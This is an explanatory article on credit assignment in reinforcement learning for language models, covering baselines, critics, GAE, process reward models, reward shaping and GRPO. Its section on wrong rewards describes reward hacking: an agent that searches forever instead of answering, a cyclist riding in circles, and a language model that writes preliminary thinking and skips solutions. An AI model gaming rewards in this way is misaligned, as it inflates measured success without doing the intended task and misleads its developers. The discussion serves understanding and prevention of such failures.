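# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning with learned critics, process reward models and LLM judges

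## What it means to give credit to a step

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that led to good results more likely. Developers use it to teach large language models to solve mathematics problems, write code, and work as agents that search the web or run programs over many rounds. Often the only score comes at the end, based on whether the answer is right or the tests pass. An attempt may contain thousands of small decisions, and the final score does not show which of them mattered. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing the credit or blame among them.

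The credit assignment problem is much older than language models. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to spread the credit for a success over the many decisions behind it. Minsky considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit. He thought this works when the decisions are nearly independent, but that a learner built that way is a weak problem solver. Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), studied the problem. *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (Barto, Sutton and Watkins) describes the thesis's design, in which one component chose the actions and a second, an "adaptive critic", turned an occasional failure signal into an evaluation at every moment. The adaptive critic is an early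 example of an auxiliary model, which is any learned model, other than the one being trained, that helps assign credit.

### From a final score to an update

The policy is the model in training, viewed as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final outcome, and a step is whatever unit of the trajectory receives credit. The outcome reward is the single score at the end, here 1 for success and 0 for failure.

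Training aims to raise the average outcome reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)]. In this formula θ stands for the policy's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), τ for a trajectory, R(τ) for its outcome reward, and E for an average over the trajectories that the policy produces. Methods that climb towards a higher J by estimating its slope go by the name of policy gradient methods. The simplest is REINFORCE, which uses this estimate:

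∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ]

The state sₜ is all the information the policy has at step t, aₜ is the action it takes, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability it gave that action. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more probable, and the reward sets how far to move them.

The formula follows from a short calculation. The average reward is a sum over trajectories of each one's probability times its reward. The gradient of a probability P equals P times the gradient of log P, so the gradient of the sum can be written as an average over sampled trajectories. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero. REINFORCE can therefore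 learn without a model of the environment, using only trajectories and their rewards.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the method makes every action in a successful trajectory more likely, mistakes included, and makes no use of failed trajectories. It is still right on average, because good actions appear in successes more often than mistakes do, but it may take a great many trajectories for this to show. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the noise gets worse as trajectories get longer, because each action's effect is mixed up with those of the actions before and after it.

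The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b(sₜ), a number that does not depend on the action receiving credit:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (R(τ) − b(sₜ)) ]

Subtracting a baseline changes the noise in the gradient but not its average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all the actions at a state must add up to 1, so an equal push on every action cancels out when each action counts as often as the policy takes it. If a policy already solves a problem nine times in ten, a baseline of 0.9 gives a success a weight of 0.1 and a failure a weight of −0.9, so each unexpected result affects the update more than each expected one.

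The natural baseline is the value of the state, the outcome reward to expect if the current policy carries on from there. Next to it stands the action value, which is the same expectation once the policy has committed itself to a particular action. The advantage is the difference between the two:

V(s) = E[R | s]

Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Since V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's choices, the advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average at the same point. Schulman and colleagues list several quantities that can replace R(τ) in the gradient without changing the gradient's average, including the reward minus a baseline, the action value and the advantage. Using the advantage gives nearly the lowest noise possible, and it makes an action more probable exactly when the action is better than the policy's average.

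Nobody knows the true advantage, so every method in this field estimates it or replaces it with something else. A wrong value estimate can push the policy in the wrong direction.

### Tokens and turns

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, set out the usual way of fitting this into the scheme above. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added to the end. The reward rₜ is zero until the model stops. Nothing is random except the policy's own choice, and so the action value is simply the reward plus the value of the state that follows:

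A(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V is the chance of success, and the advantage of a token or a line of reasoning is how much it changes that chance. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated this change for lines of reasoning on part of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and found that most lines barely affected the chance of a correct answer. In one solution they print, a single line contains the key idea, and the model always finishes correctly after it. Dividing credit evenly therefore gives most of it to text that made little difference.

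For an agent, credit can also be assigned to a turn, which is one complete output of the model followed by the environment's response, such as a page of search results or an error message. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, treats the whole output as the action. The environment's response may be random, and the model sees only part of the environment's state. Zhang puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A method can assign credit to turns, to the tokens within them, or to both. If it works only at the turn level, it can compute an advantage for each turn and give the same value to every token in that turn.

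### A search that ends in failure

Suppose an agent has three turns to answer a factual question. It searches, picks a page from the results, and answers. The same query always returns the same results and the pages never change, so the transitions are deterministic. The agent's chance of success is 0.4 at the start, and a good search raises it to 0.6. The agent then picks the wrong page, which lowers the chance to 0.15, and answers incorrectly.

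| Turn | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage | Equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches well | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Picks the wrong page | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.45 | −0.4 |
| Answers wrongly | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.4 |

The advantages add up to −0.4, which is the outcome (0) minus the starting value (0.4). The intermediate values cancel because each enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. True advantages therefore divide among the steps exactly the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome expected under the policy at the start.

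In the last column, the method subtracts a baseline of 0.4 from the outcome and gives the result to every turn. The good search receives −0.4, so the update makes it less likely. The answer receives as much blame as the choice of page, even though the expected outcome was already low before the answer.

Equal credit is still correct on average. Among all the trajectories that begin with this same search, 60% succeed. The search receives +0.6 in those and −0.4 in the others, so its average credit is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.2, exactly its advantage. But single scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.49, more than twice the effect itself. It takes 24 trajectories containing the search to bring the standard error down to 0.1, half the size of the effect. Good step-level credit would give the +0.2 from one trajectory, even a failed one. The whole appeal of credit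 assignment is that it needs fewer trajectories, but it requires a way to obtain the values 0.6 and 0.15.

Those numbers depend on the agent's policy, so the right credit for the same step changes as training changes the policy. Suppose that the agent picks the right page 60% of the time and then succeeds 90% of the time. If it had the habit of going back to the results whenever a page proved useless, its chance of success after the wrong page might be 0.5 instead of 0.15. Its chance before the choice, which averages over the pages it might pick, would then rise from 0.6 to 0.74, and the same wrong choice would lower its chance of success by 0.24 instead of 0.45. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of picking up a key, which is worth nothing to an agent that will not go on to open the door.

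The sum also relied on the search engine being predictable. Suppose the same query brings good results half the time, leaving a 0.6 chance of success, and poor results half the time, leaving a 0.3 chance. The action value of the query is then 0.45, and its advantage is +0.05. If the agent gets the good results, its chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but 0.15 of that increase is luck. The luck averages out over many searches, but in any single trajectory the change in value reflects both the quality of the action and the environment's response to it.

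### Three things that go by the name of credit

Researchers agree on the informal idea of credit but measure it in many ways, as Pignatelli and colleagues document. Three meanings of credit matter most for language models, and the same step can receive different credit depending on which one is used.

One is a change in predicted success, like the +0.2 for the search. This goes back to *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988), which proposed assigning credit by the difference between successive predictions, rather than between a prediction and the actual outcome as conventional methods did. With a predictor, you can compute this change from a single trajectory, but it is only as accurate as the predictor and it includes the luck just described.

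Credit can also mean a step's causal contribution, which is how much the outcome would differ, on average, if the agent had done something else at that point and then carried on in the same way. This contribution is defined only relative to a chosen alternative. Suppose again that the agent picks the right page 60% of the time, with a 0.9 chance of success from there, and otherwise picks the wrong one, with a 0.15 chance, so that its average chance of success is 0.6, as before. Compared with picking the right page, picking the wrong one lowers the chance of success by 0.75. Compared with picking an equally useless page, it makes no difference. Compared with a new action sampled from the agent's own policy, it lowers the chance by 0.45, which is the advantage again. Zhang accordingly defines credit as a contrast with a declared reference action, and requires both branches to start from the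 same restored state and continue under the same conditions. If an agent's written record omits part of that state, the record alone may not be enough to determine even whether a step helped or hurt.

The last is a reader's opinion that a step looks good. A person or a model reading the failed trajectory might well approve of the final answer if it was clearly written and faithful to the page in front of the agent, although the chance of success fell by 0.15 when the agent gave it. The same reader might excuse the choice of page because its title looked right. Such opinions can take into account things that counts of wins and losses miss, such as an invalid argument behind a correct result. But they need not add up to the outcome minus the starting value, and a persuasive step can be rated highly without making success any likelier. Zhang warns against merging predictive value, plausibility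 and causal contribution into one number called "credit". The warning matters in practice because a training algorithm will run with any of the three in place of the advantage.

### Four families of method

For the question of scaling, the useful way to sort the methods is by the learned machinery that each one needs besides the policy.

Some methods, such as REINFORCE and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), assign credit without a learned critic. GRPO samples several attempts at the same prompt and gives every token in an attempt the same credit, based on how that attempt's reward compares with the group's average. VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, gets finer credit by running the policy again from intermediate points. If the search agent starts ten times from its good search results and succeeds six times, the estimated value there is 0.6. These estimates come from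 real outcomes, but they require extra sampling.

A second family of methods adds a network, much smaller than the policy, that predicts success or progress. It can need little compute because it may take as input the internal activations of a large model that has already processed the text, so it does not have to learn to understand language from scratch.

The third family of methods trains a separate model, often about the size of the policy. A critic learns to predict the value of the current policy at each point. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe the usual method, which takes a pretrained language model, replaces its output layer with one that produces a single number, and trains it alongside the policy to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the actual outcomes. A process reward model (PRM) scores intermediate steps, and developers use the scores as rewards or to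 rank answers. A PRM's score is a prediction of success if its training labels record how often continuations from a step succeed, but it is closer to an opinion if they record whether an annotator thought the step was correct.

The fourth family uses a language model as the judge. Developers prompt or lightly train it to read the trajectory and assess its steps, and it can explain in words, for example, that the agent opened a page about a different person with the same name. Zhang finds no direct counterpart to this in earlier reinforcement learning. Zhang classes critics, PRMs and judges as proxies until someone checks their scores against real continuations or interventions.

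## How an auxiliary model's errors reach the policy

A training algorithm can use an auxiliary model's numerical output in three places, and the effect of an error on the policy depends on which one it uses. Below, M(s) is the model's output at state s, and R is the outcome reward.

When the auxiliary model's output M(s) is used as a baseline, it is subtracted from the real outcome R, so a step's credit is R − M(sₜ). When it is used as a bootstrapped target, M(sₜ₊₁) replaces the outcome, so a step's credit is M(sₜ₊₁) − M(sₜ) and doesn't depend on what happened later in the trajectory. When it is used as a reward, it is added to the score that training maximises, which becomes R + M(s₁) + M(s₂) + … over the states the agent reaches.

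In the earlier search example, the agent's chance of success starts at 0.4, rises to 0.6 after a good search, falls to 0.15 after the wrong page, and drops to 0 after a wrong answer. Suppose a model predicts all these values correctly except the 0.6, which it predicts as 0.9.

### A wrong baseline adds noise

A baseline b(sₜ) contributes the following to the expected gradient at state sₜ:

Σₐ π(a | sₜ) · ∇ log π(a | sₜ) · b(sₜ) = b(sₜ) · Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) = b(sₜ) · ∇1 = 0

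The first equality replaces π times the gradient of log π with the gradient of π. It also moves b outside the sum, which works only because b is the same for every action. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and the expression is zero even if b is inaccurate.

An inaccurate baseline can increase the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its average. After the good search, the agent picks the right page 60% of the time, and doing so raises its chance of success from 0.15 to 0.9. If a single parameter controls that choice through the usual logistic function, the average gradient is 0.18 with a baseline of 0.6 (the true value), with a baseline of 0.9, and with no baseline. The variance of an estimate from one trajectory is 0.032 with the true value, but 0.076 with a baseline of 0.9, the same as with no baseline. Training with the inaccurate baseline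 therefore needs about 2.3 times as many trajectories as training with the true value to estimate the gradient at this choice with the same precision.

The proof also allows a baseline to use information that the policy cannot see. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a sufficient condition, which is that the extra information is independent of the token receiving credit, given the history. A reference solution meets this condition, but the trajectory's later tokens, its reward and the environment's later feedback do not. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model solved Sudoku by filling one cell per turn while its critic saw the completed grid. The critic served only as a baseline, so seeing the grid could help only by reducing noise. The critic with extra information beat an ordinary critic on all four of the paper's tasks, with the largest gain on Sudoku.

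A careless implementation can break the independence condition by training the critic on a batch of trajectories before using it to compute baselines for that same batch. The critic's predictions then already depend on the outcomes. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the critic fits the batch perfectly, so every difference between prediction and result is zero and the policy receives no gradient. They therefore update the policy using the critic as it was before training on that batch.

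An unbiased baseline can still affect where training ends up. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained policies to choose among three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines with the same variance, one above the minimum-variance baseline and one equally far below it. Some runs with the low baseline settled permanently on the action worth 0.7, while every plotted run with the high baseline found the best action. A low baseline makes most results count as better than expected, so the policy repeats whatever it has just tried. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also concludes that the value baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive. Both papers' proofs concern the natural policy gradient, a variant that enlarges the update for rarely chosen actions. The results may therefore carry over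 only loosely to language models, but they suggest that a baseline that is too high is safer than one that is too low.

### A wrong target adds bias

When the same model supplies bootstrapped targets, the good search receives 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 instead of +0.2. This error is the same on every trajectory, so averaging over more trajectories does not reduce it. If a different query leads to results with a true value of 0.7, and the model predicts that value correctly, that query receives only +0.3. Training then shifts the policy towards the good search, even though the other query is better.

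The error does less harm to the choice of page. Picking the wrong page now receives 0.15 − 0.9 = −0.75 instead of −0.45, and picking the right page receives 0 instead of +0.3. Both fall by 0.3, so the gap between them is unchanged. The model's estimate for the state where the agent chooses acts as a baseline for both choices. An overestimate therefore gives too much credit to the step that leads into a state, but leaves the choices made at that state correctly ranked.

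Most algorithms with a critic mix real outcomes and predictions. The standard recipe is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed and named. It starts from the one-step change in prediction and adds up later changes with shrinking weights:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here V is the critic's prediction, and γ and λ are numbers between 0 and 1. Setting γ below 1 discounts later rewards and biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) notes that language-model training commonly uses γ = 1. With γ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, δₜ is V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) at every step except the last, where it is R minus the last prediction, as *Limite 1B* (2026) writes out.

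The parameter λ sets how much the algorithm relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the credit uses no predictions beyond the next state's. At λ = 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel and the credit is R − V(sₜ), so the critic serves only as a baseline. For values between 0 and 1, an error e in the prediction for the next state adds (1 − λ)e to the step's credit. The table gives the credit for each turn of the failed search, first with correct values and then with the erroneous 0.9.

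| λ | Good search: correct / 0.9 | Wrong page: correct / 0.9 | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 / −0.4 | −0.6 / −0.9 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 / +0.09 | −0.53 / −0.83 | −0.15 |
| 0 | +0.2 / +0.5 | −0.45 / −0.75 | −0.15 |

At λ = 1 the model's error cannot affect the search's credit, but the search still receives −0.4 for a failure it did not cause. A better critic would not change this, because if predictions lie between 0 and 1, R − V(sₜ) can never be positive in a failed trajectory or negative in a successful one. Its size varies from step to step, but only with how promising the position was before the step, not with what the step did to it. Even with perfect values, the good search gets positive credit from this trajectory only when λ is below about 0.39. To separate good steps from bad ones within a single trajectory, the algorithm has to bootstrap, which means relying on the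 model's predictions for later states.

How much to trust the model depends on how many trajectories are available. With λ = 0 and the faulty model, the search's credit is always wrong by 0.3, a squared error of 0.09. With λ = 1, the credit is noisy but right on average, and its expected squared error is 0.24 divided by the number of trajectories that contain the search. With three or more such trajectories, λ = 1 has the smaller expected squared error. If the model were wrong by only 0.05, λ = 1 would need 96 trajectories to match λ = 0.

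Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, extend this reasoning to the direction of the whole gradient. They approximate the expected cosine similarity between a batch's gradient and the true one (1 means the same direction) as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of trajectories in the batch, ν measures the estimator's noise, and c is the cosine similarity between the estimator's average gradient and the true one. A larger batch shrinks ν/B. It cannot raise the result above c, and a critic's bias lowers c.

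They compared GRPO, which has no critic, with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which usually has one. Any fixed λ below 1 gives the real outcome almost no weight at the start of a long trajectory, so they tied λ to length. With the heaviest bootstrapping, meaning the most reliance on the critic's estimates, the outcome's weight in the first token's credit could fall to about 0.00005, while with the lightest it stayed near one half. On mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter policy, GRPO beat the heavily bootstrapped PPO at batches of 1,024 trajectories or more and matched the lighter versions at the largest batch, 4,096. With agents working in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, the lighter versions of PPO stayed ahead until the largest batch, 2,048, where the methods tied. In a simulated running task of 200 steps, the lighter versions still led at 65,536. The terminal result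 rests on one training run per setting, but it fits the pattern that longer and more complex tasks are noisier, so a biased critic keeps its advantage up to larger batches.

### A wrong reward changes the goal

Suppose the algorithm adds the model's score to the reward and, for simplicity, the model scores only the search results. A trajectory that reaches the overrated results then earns 0.9 even if it fails. The overrated query earns 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 on average, and the better query from before earns 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so the best policy for the new reward chooses the worse query. If the agent may repeat its search, three searches earn 2.7, while searching, picking a page and answering earns at most 1.9, so the agent gets the most reward by searching repeatedly and never answering.

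Correcting the model would not fix this. At the true value of 0.6, three searches would still earn 1.8, while an attempt to answer would earn 1.2 on average. The problem is that the agent is rewarded every time it reaches a state. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an early experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding up learned step scores taught a language model to write preliminary thinking and skip the solution.

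These are cases of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test. A measured reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_measured(π) < J_measured(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average total reward. This is very strict. They prove that if every possible policy that chooses at random is allowed, two reward functions escape hackability only when one of them is constant. They suggest that learned rewards may serve better as aids to learning than as goals to optimise, though they add that their conservative definition weakens this conclusion.

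*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold for hacking by comparing the trained agent with a base policy. The measured reward must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the measured reward leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's. A small distortion is therefore not hacking if the agent still ends up better than it began. If an agent started with a 0.4 chance of success and learned to search forever, that would be hacking under either definition.

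### Rewards that cancel

There is a safe way to add intermediate rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered extra rewards of the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. They proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also showed that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other form can make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment.

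For trajectories that end, with γ = 1, the reason is that the intermediate potentials cancel, just as the intermediate values do when advantages are added up. The total reward becomes

R + Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The agent's actions affect the last state but not the first, so Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, requires the potential to be zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit. In his counterexample, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with zero reward. If the final potential is zero, the guarantee holds however wrong Φ is, and even while Φ changes during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points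 out.

With the faulty model as Φ, the failed search receives shaped rewards of +0.5, −0.75 and −0.15, which add up to −0.4. The rewards for any successful trajectory from the same start add up to +0.6, so the difference is 1, as it was before shaping. Repeating the search adds 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

Those three rewards are also the credits that GAE gave at λ = 0, where the error did bias the policy. Schulman and colleagues explain that GAE is equivalent to shaping the reward with the critic as potential and then discounting later shaped rewards by λ. If the algorithm credits each step with all the shaped rewards that follow it, the sum is R − Φ(sₜ), and the potential becomes a baseline. Errors in the potential then don't bias the policy, but the algorithm still cannot give a good step and a bad step in the same trajectory opposite signs. Discounting the later terms makes opposite signs possible,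 but errors can then bias the policy, because the theorem covers the training objective and not an estimate that cuts the sum short.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system that learns from a language model's feedback should put it in this form or justify doing otherwise. Many natural rewards do not fit this form. In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) prove that a bonus for a type of action, such as checking or revising work, can change which policy is best. They train their agent controller on final results alone. Giving a milestone bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus can change which trajectories the agent prefers.

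### What an auxiliary model must supply

How accurate a model must be depends on its role. If a baseline is badly wrong, training only needs more trajectories. A bootstrapped target needs errors smaller than the effects of single steps, which is hard to achieve when most steps barely change the chance of success. For the search, the model's error of 0.3 was larger than the step's effect of +0.2.

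The model also has to distinguish between states within a trajectory. It can score well on overall accuracy without doing so, because much of the variation in outcomes can come from some problems being harder than others. A model that predicted 0.4 at every state, based only on this problem's difficulty, would have exactly the right value at the start. Used as bootstrapped targets, its predictions would assign no credit or blame to the search or the choice of page, and the whole −0.4 to the answer.

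A critic's predictions can also go out of date as the policy changes. Once the agent has learned to go back to the results from a useless page, a critic that still predicts the old values assigns the wrong choice a loss of 0.45, although the true loss has fallen to 0.24. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a value, unlike an ordinary reward, depends on the current policy. A critic therefore needs continual retraining or some other information about the policy it is evaluating.

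How well a model resists reward hacking depends on how it is used as well as on the model itself. Shan and colleagues regard value estimates as resistant because using them as baselines leaves the objective unchanged on average. A critic used for bootstrapping can draw the policy toward states the critic overrates, but if the critic keeps training on real outcomes, failures in those states correct its estimates. A frozen model whose scores serve as rewards gets no such correction, so training leads the policy to produce the outputs that the model overrates more and more often.

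Finally, the model has to fit within the available memory and compute. A critic as large as the policy needs its own memory and training time. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) cuts peak memory by 20% by replacing such a critic with two much smaller ones. The relevant alternative is to use the same compute to sample more trajectories, which reduces noise without adding a critic's bias.

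## Comparing whole trajectories, and why large training runs adopted it

Training without a critic is the simplest way to avoid a critic's errors. If a policy attempts the same problem several times, the average outcome estimates the value at the start of that problem. RLOO and GRPO use this average as a baseline. They don't estimate the value at any later point, so they give every step in a trajectory the same credit.

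### A group of five attempts

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) samples G trajectories for a prompt and compares each outcome Rᵢ with the average of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

One attempt does not influence the others, so this baseline does not depend on the actions receiving credit and leaves the average gradient unchanged. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) argued for RLOO on the ground that a pretrained language model starts from a good policy, which makes noise less of a problem than in classical reinforcement learning.

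*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose the search agent attempts its question five times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49.

| Method | Each success | Each failure |
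|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +0.75 | −0.5 |
| Group mean subtracted | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| GRPO | +1.22 | −0.82 |

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If one of the three failures is the trajectory in which the agent searched well, picked the wrong page and answered wrongly, the tokens in the good search get −0.82, the same as those in the bad choice of page.

The group mean includes the attempt's own outcome, which breaks the independence condition for a baseline. This is harmless because Rᵢ − mean(R) equals (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage. With G = 5 attempts, the update is a fifth smaller but has the same average direction.

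Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it doubles the credit on a problem that the policy solves half the time and multiplies the credit by ten on one that it solves one time in a hundred. Problems that the policy almost never or almost always solves therefore get extra weight. Since 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p), training raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over the problems instead of the average success rate. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. Wei and colleagues preferred it for their simulated control tasks, where rewards are continuous and the standard deviations of different groups can differ by orders of magnitude. Dividing can then inflate the credit in groups whose attempts barely differ.

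GRPO takes the rest of its machinery from PPO. For each token it computes the ratio ρ of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the attempt, and it maximises the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token with positive credit has become more than 1 + ε times as likely as before, the expression stops growing and the token gets no further push. The same happens to a token with negative credit when its ratio falls below 1 − ε. DeepSeek also added a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Its team made only one update per batch of attempts, so the ratio was 1 when they computed the gradient, and apart from the penalty the update was REINFORCE with a rescaled group baseline.

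Variants also differ in how they average over tokens. *DeepSeekMath* averages within each attempt first, so a token in a 10,000-token failure is penalized a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token failure. The developers of Dr. GRPO objected that this lets wrong answers grow long. DAPO, the variant that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which weights all tokens equally but lets long failures dominate the update. To avoid this, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to averaging within attempts in *FlashREINFORCE*. Both rules affect how much a long attempt counts as a whole, but they give every step within it the same credit.

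### When every attempt ends the same way

If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every outcome equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The probability of this is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

A group of attempts is uninformative if all of them are correct or all are incorrect. For the search agent, with p = 0.4 and five attempts, the probability of this is about 9%. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 44% of 16-attempt groups are uninformative, and at a success rate of 1% this rises to 85%. DAPO discards these groups. Filtering does not change the average direction of the reward gradient, since the discarded groups would have added nothing to it, but the developer still spends compute generating them.

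An accurate critic could use those attempts. In a group where all five searches fail, the true advantages of the failed trajectory are still +0.2, −0.45 and −0.15, because they depend on how the chance of success changed at each step, not on the other four attempts. So the difference between whole-trajectory and step-level credit is largest on problems that the policy almost never solves.

At the start of a problem, on the other hand, a critic has very little to offer. The RLOO advantage has a variance of

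σ² · (1 + 1/(G − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the outcome and also the variance that would remain with a perfect baseline. Five attempts cost 25% in extra variance and sixteen cost 7%. A critic has to earn its place with what it predicts about later points in the trajectory.

### What leaving out the critic saves

*DeepSeekMath* drops the critic for two reasons. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. And when only the last token gets a reward, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says the critic and its optimizer state (the running averages the optimizer stores for each parameter) take up close to half of a run's memory.

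The saving in compute is smaller, because generating the attempts takes more compute than any other step. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with agents in a computer terminal, generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time. At the largest batch, GRPO matched PPO's scores with 18 to 29% less compute. With small batches, the critic saved more compute than it used. PPO with 128 trajectories per update did as well as GRPO with 512, and took 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter policy and one training run per setting, so they are weak evidence for the exact figures.

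The paper that introduced GRPO made training without a critic popular, but its method still used a learned reward model. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question and scored them with this model, and training raised a 7-billion-parameter policy from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark. The same paper also reports a version in which a PRM scored every line of reasoning. The algorithm normalised these scores over the whole group and gave each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own line and all later ones. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, this version beat GRPO with outcome scores alone, which is a small piece of evidence that finer credit helps.

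### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) went further and scored mathematics and coding answers with fixed rules instead of a reward model. Training with GRPO and these rules raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The paper lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned PRM is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it uses more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

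The objection about hacking applies to scores that training adds up as rewards. It is much weaker for scores used as a baseline or a potential, because these uses leave the goal of training unchanged. The difficulty of judging correctness applies to PRMs that label steps right or wrong, and less to models that predict how often the policy will succeed from a given point. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures do not prove that PRMs cannot work.

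The expanded version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2025, argues that the final reward is hard for a critic to predict from a partial answer, because a model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote first. In the paper's comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, a common default, but came close to it at λ = 1. At λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline, so the comparison is evidence against bootstrapping from that critic, but it doesn't show that accurate values would be useless.

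### Kimi's case against value models

Moonshot AI trained without a value model partly to save compute, but *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) also offers the hypothesis that value models are unsuited to teaching a model to reason. In the paper's example, a half-finished solution has two possible next steps, one leading straight to the answer and one containing an error. Even a perfect value function would rate the erroneous step lower, so ordinary credit assignment would penalise it. The team want the model to take such detours, because a model that makes an error and recovers from it is learning to reason by trial and error. They therefore reward the whole chain of reasoning whenever its final answer is right.

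Value assumes that the current policy continues, so it already includes every recovery the policy is likely to make. This definition does not support the argument in this form. As an example, consider the version of the search agent that often goes back when a page is useless, with enough turns to do so. It has good search results and a 0.74 chance of success, then makes a mistake and recovers. The last column shows the credit from a group in which two of five attempts succeed.

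| Turn | Chance after | True advantage | Group mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the wrong page | 0.5 | −0.24 | +0.6 |
| Goes back to the results | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Picks the right page | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Answers correctly | 1 | +0.1 | +0.6 |

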